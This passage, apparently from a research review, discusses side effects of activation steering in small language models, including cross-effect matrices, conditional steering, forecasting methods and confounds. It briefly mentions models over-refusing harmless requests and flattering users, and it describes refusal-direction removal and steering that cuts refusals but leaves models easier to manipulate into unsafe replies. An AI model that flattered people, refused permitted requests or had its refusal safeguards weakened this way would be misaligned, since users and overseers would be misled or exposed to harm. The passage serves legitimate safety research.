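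The standard setting used the same KL limit on harmless prompts as Arditi and colleagues. Without this limit, steering was often more effective, but entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled.

Conditional steering is meant to avoid these side effects by intervening only on relevant prompts. The software compares each prompt's activation with a condition vector and steers only if their cosine similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as steering without the KL limit, and its side effects were closer to those of the standard setting. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than either of those settings, with slightly more entanglement than the standard one.

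It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the everyday instructions used to set the threshold. It also left some side effects in the other cases.

Conditional steering is useful in practice but provides little evidence about separability. Suppose a vector changes both refusal and flattery, and a filter applies it only to harmful requests. The vector still changes both on those requests, but a test of flattery on ordinary requests will show no side effect because the filter does not apply the vector to them.

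### The cross-effect matrix

Siu and colleagues steered a few behaviours and measured many. Ong and colleagues steered nearly every behaviour they measured, so they could compare the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B with the effect of steering B on A. The behaviours included empathy, the use of analogies and strictness in refusing. They studied Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

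For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They used it to steer the model at five strengths, from negative to positive, and generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each strength. This produced about 128,000 replies per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

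A line fitted to the scores shows how much each behaviour changes with the steering strength. If a score rises from 2.0 to 2.4 as the strength goes from −2 to 2, the slope is 0.1 per unit and the total change is 0.4 points. These totals form the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| Steered behaviour | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosing uncertainty | Change in strictness of refusal |
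|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +1.0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Strictness of refusal | −0.3 | 0 | +0.9 |

The diagonal entries show the intended effects, and the off-diagonal entries show side effects. If each vector changed only its own behaviour, the off-diagonal entries would all be zero.

In the real matrices, 33% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen. That is about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant change was 0.20 points in Gemma-3-4B and 0.25 in the other two models, where 0.25 is equivalent to one reply in four moving by a full point. The largest change in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model volunteer more suggestions.

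These figures measure the change from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive. Steering in only one direction from the unaltered model would produce about half as much change. However, the study could not reliably detect changes below about 0.10 to 0.12 points, so the remaining pairs may not be independent.

As a control, the researchers steered along random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength, and scores changed by only about 0.007 points. Moving activations a long way is therefore not enough to produce side effects as large as those they found. However, this control used only one random seed and covered only six entries of the matrix.

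### Side effects that run in opposite directions

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A thorough answer may include more caveats, while a model that keeps expressing doubt may address fewer points.

Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen). The opposite signs are unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers randomly split the prompts into halves, both effects kept their signs in both halves at least 95% of the time.

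No measure of similarity between two directions can predict such a pair correctly, because the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A. Even for the other pairs, similarity predicted side effects poorly. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% of the variation in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of five variants explained 23%, but different variants did best in different models, and choosing the right one would require measuring the side effects first.

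One common safety check is whether a new steering vector is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction. In these models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal. The estimates are imprecise, but they rule out the moderately strong correlation that such a check would need.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. Their method represents the steered behaviour by its steering direction v and the measured behaviour by a linear probe r, which reads a later layer. Between the two is a matrix W, fitted to ordinary replies, that estimates how the later layer's activation depends on the earlier one. The forecast is

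predicted effect = r · (Wv)

Suppose the first behaviour's steering direction is v = (1, 0), the layers in between turn it into Wv = (1, 0.5), and the second behaviour's probe is r = (0, 1). The forecast is r · Wv = 0.5, even though v and r are orthogonal. The reverse forecast uses the second behaviour's steering direction and the first behaviour's probe, so it can have a different size or sign.

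The method needed only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model. To test it, the researchers left out one behaviour at a time and compared the predicted ranking of its side effects with the measured one. For the 37 to 46 behaviours with reliable probes, the rank correlation was 0.27 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based on cosine similarity between directions scored 0.14 to 0.28.

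For the 10% of side effects with the largest forecasts, the method predicted the right sign 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But cosine similarity was right for 66–75% of its own top 10%, and the difference was too small to be sure that the method is better. The method was also worse at finding the largest side effects than knowing which behaviours are usually sensitive to steering. Checking only the top 10% of its forecasts would find about a fifth of the largest effects.

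Most of the error came from the probes. Even when the researchers steered the model and applied the same probes to the actual change in activations, the predictions correlated with the measured side effects at only 0.27–0.45. Fitting new vectors to those side effects raised the correlation to 0.65–0.70. The vector that best detects a behaviour in ordinary text therefore differs from the one that best predicts how steering will change that behaviour.

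### Do side effects mean that the concepts are entangled?

The simplest explanation for widespread side effects is that the model's representations of the behaviours overlap, but the intervention or the measurement could also produce these effects.

Excessive steering damages a model's text, which could change many scores at once. To limit this, Ong and colleagues chose, for each behaviour, the widest range of steering strengths at which the replies stayed coherent. Within that range, scores mostly changed linearly with strength, so the side effects did not appear only at the extremes. Steering turned out to exceed the limits for three behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, but these contributed only about 3% of the total side effects.

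Response length is a more serious alternative explanation. A single pattern, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, explained about 64% of the variation in the matrices. Steering that made a model elaborate more also made it offer more examples, suggestions and background. The more strongly a steered behaviour showed this pattern, the more the steering tended to lengthen replies (correlation 0.93–0.94).

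The replies probably did change in content, and the side effects were not just a result of the judge giving longer replies higher scores. The researchers estimated how each score depends on length in unsteered replies and removed that effect, and the pattern remained. A simple model based on length explained at most 19% of the side effects. Still, many of the side effects seem to be one change counted many times. Without the dominant pattern, the median side effect was 0.08–0.14 points, close to the limit of what the study could detect.

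Some of these behaviours also cannot vary independently. For example, a model that more often answers only what the user asked must less often volunteer suggestions, however it represents the two behaviours. Pairs of behaviours that almost never occurred together in ordinary replies made up 12–17% of the significant side effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so they do not account for the overall result.

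The judges are a weaker point. A second judge from another model family ranked replies much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93, but two models can make the same mistakes. One of the researchers also rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The researcher's ratings and the judge's met the researchers' standard for agreement on only four behaviours. In Siu and colleagues' benchmark, the largest side effects also depend on the least reliable judgements. Agreement between people and the judge averaged 0.71 for social behaviours and 0.92 for refusal, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

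A change in format can also look like a change in opinion. When Siu and colleagues asked Llama to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements, about two thirds of its replies across the standard experiments were not valid choices, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options instead. Even by this measure, steering against hallucination moved different models in opposite political directions.

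Both projects used small models, with 12 billion parameters at most. Within that range, there is no sign that larger models keep behaviours further apart. Side effects were more common in Gemma-3-12B than in Gemma-3-4B, and Siu and colleagues found that refusal steering affected social behaviours most, whether the Qwen model had 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. The results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies now deploy, which might keep behaviours further apart.

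The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the direction was poorly chosen. Ong and colleagues kept a steering vector only if it changed its target behaviour as intended, which left 52 of 67 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. This filter removes vectors that fail or act in reverse, as some did in earlier work reviewed in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, but it can keep vectors that also encode something besides the target behaviour. According to the same review, spurious biases contributed substantially to how well steering worked on individual inputs.

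The dominant pattern could arise if the prompts that express a behaviour generally call for more effort than those that suppress it. Every difference in means would then contain the same "more effort" component c, so that v_A = u_A + c and v_B = u_B + c. Steering along either vector would make the model elaborate, even if u_A and u_B had no effect on each other's behaviour. Random directions would contain almost none of c, so the random control could not reveal this problem. Researchers could test this explanation by removing c from every vector and steering again.

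There is already some evidence that a better direction can reduce side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised refusal directions reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA less than the ordinary ones did. The two hallucination methods affected Llama in opposite ways, so a side effect can come from the particular vector rather than the concept. The matrices are therefore strong evidence that ordinary steering vectors change more than the behaviour they target, but weaker evidence that no vector could change one behaviour alone.

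### Why general benchmarks can stay stable

Arditi and colleagues found little change on general ability tests after removing refusal, and Siu and colleagues found the same for reasoning. These results are compatible with widespread side effects, because a multiple-choice test records only which option the model gives the highest probability. If the right option leads by 2 units of log probability and steering reduces the lead to 1.7, the score does not change. The same small shift could alter the tone of a written reply, or change whether the model agrees with a user when agreement and disagreement are about equally likely.

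Total scores also hide changes that cancel out. If steering makes 60 out of 1,000 answers newly wrong and 55 newly right, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, although more than a tenth of the answers have changed. Questions about school science also don't test whether steering changes how often the model flatters people or pretends to be human.

Even a test of the right behaviour can miss a side effect if its prompts are too easy. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examines steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The steering reduced these refusals, largely preserved general abilities, and left the models about as safe as before on straightforward harmful requests. But it made them significantly easier to manipulate into unsafe replies, even when the method explicitly controlled for refusal. Steering models to rely more faithfully on a supplied document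 also preserved fluency and benchmark scores but had side effects that appeared on harder tests.
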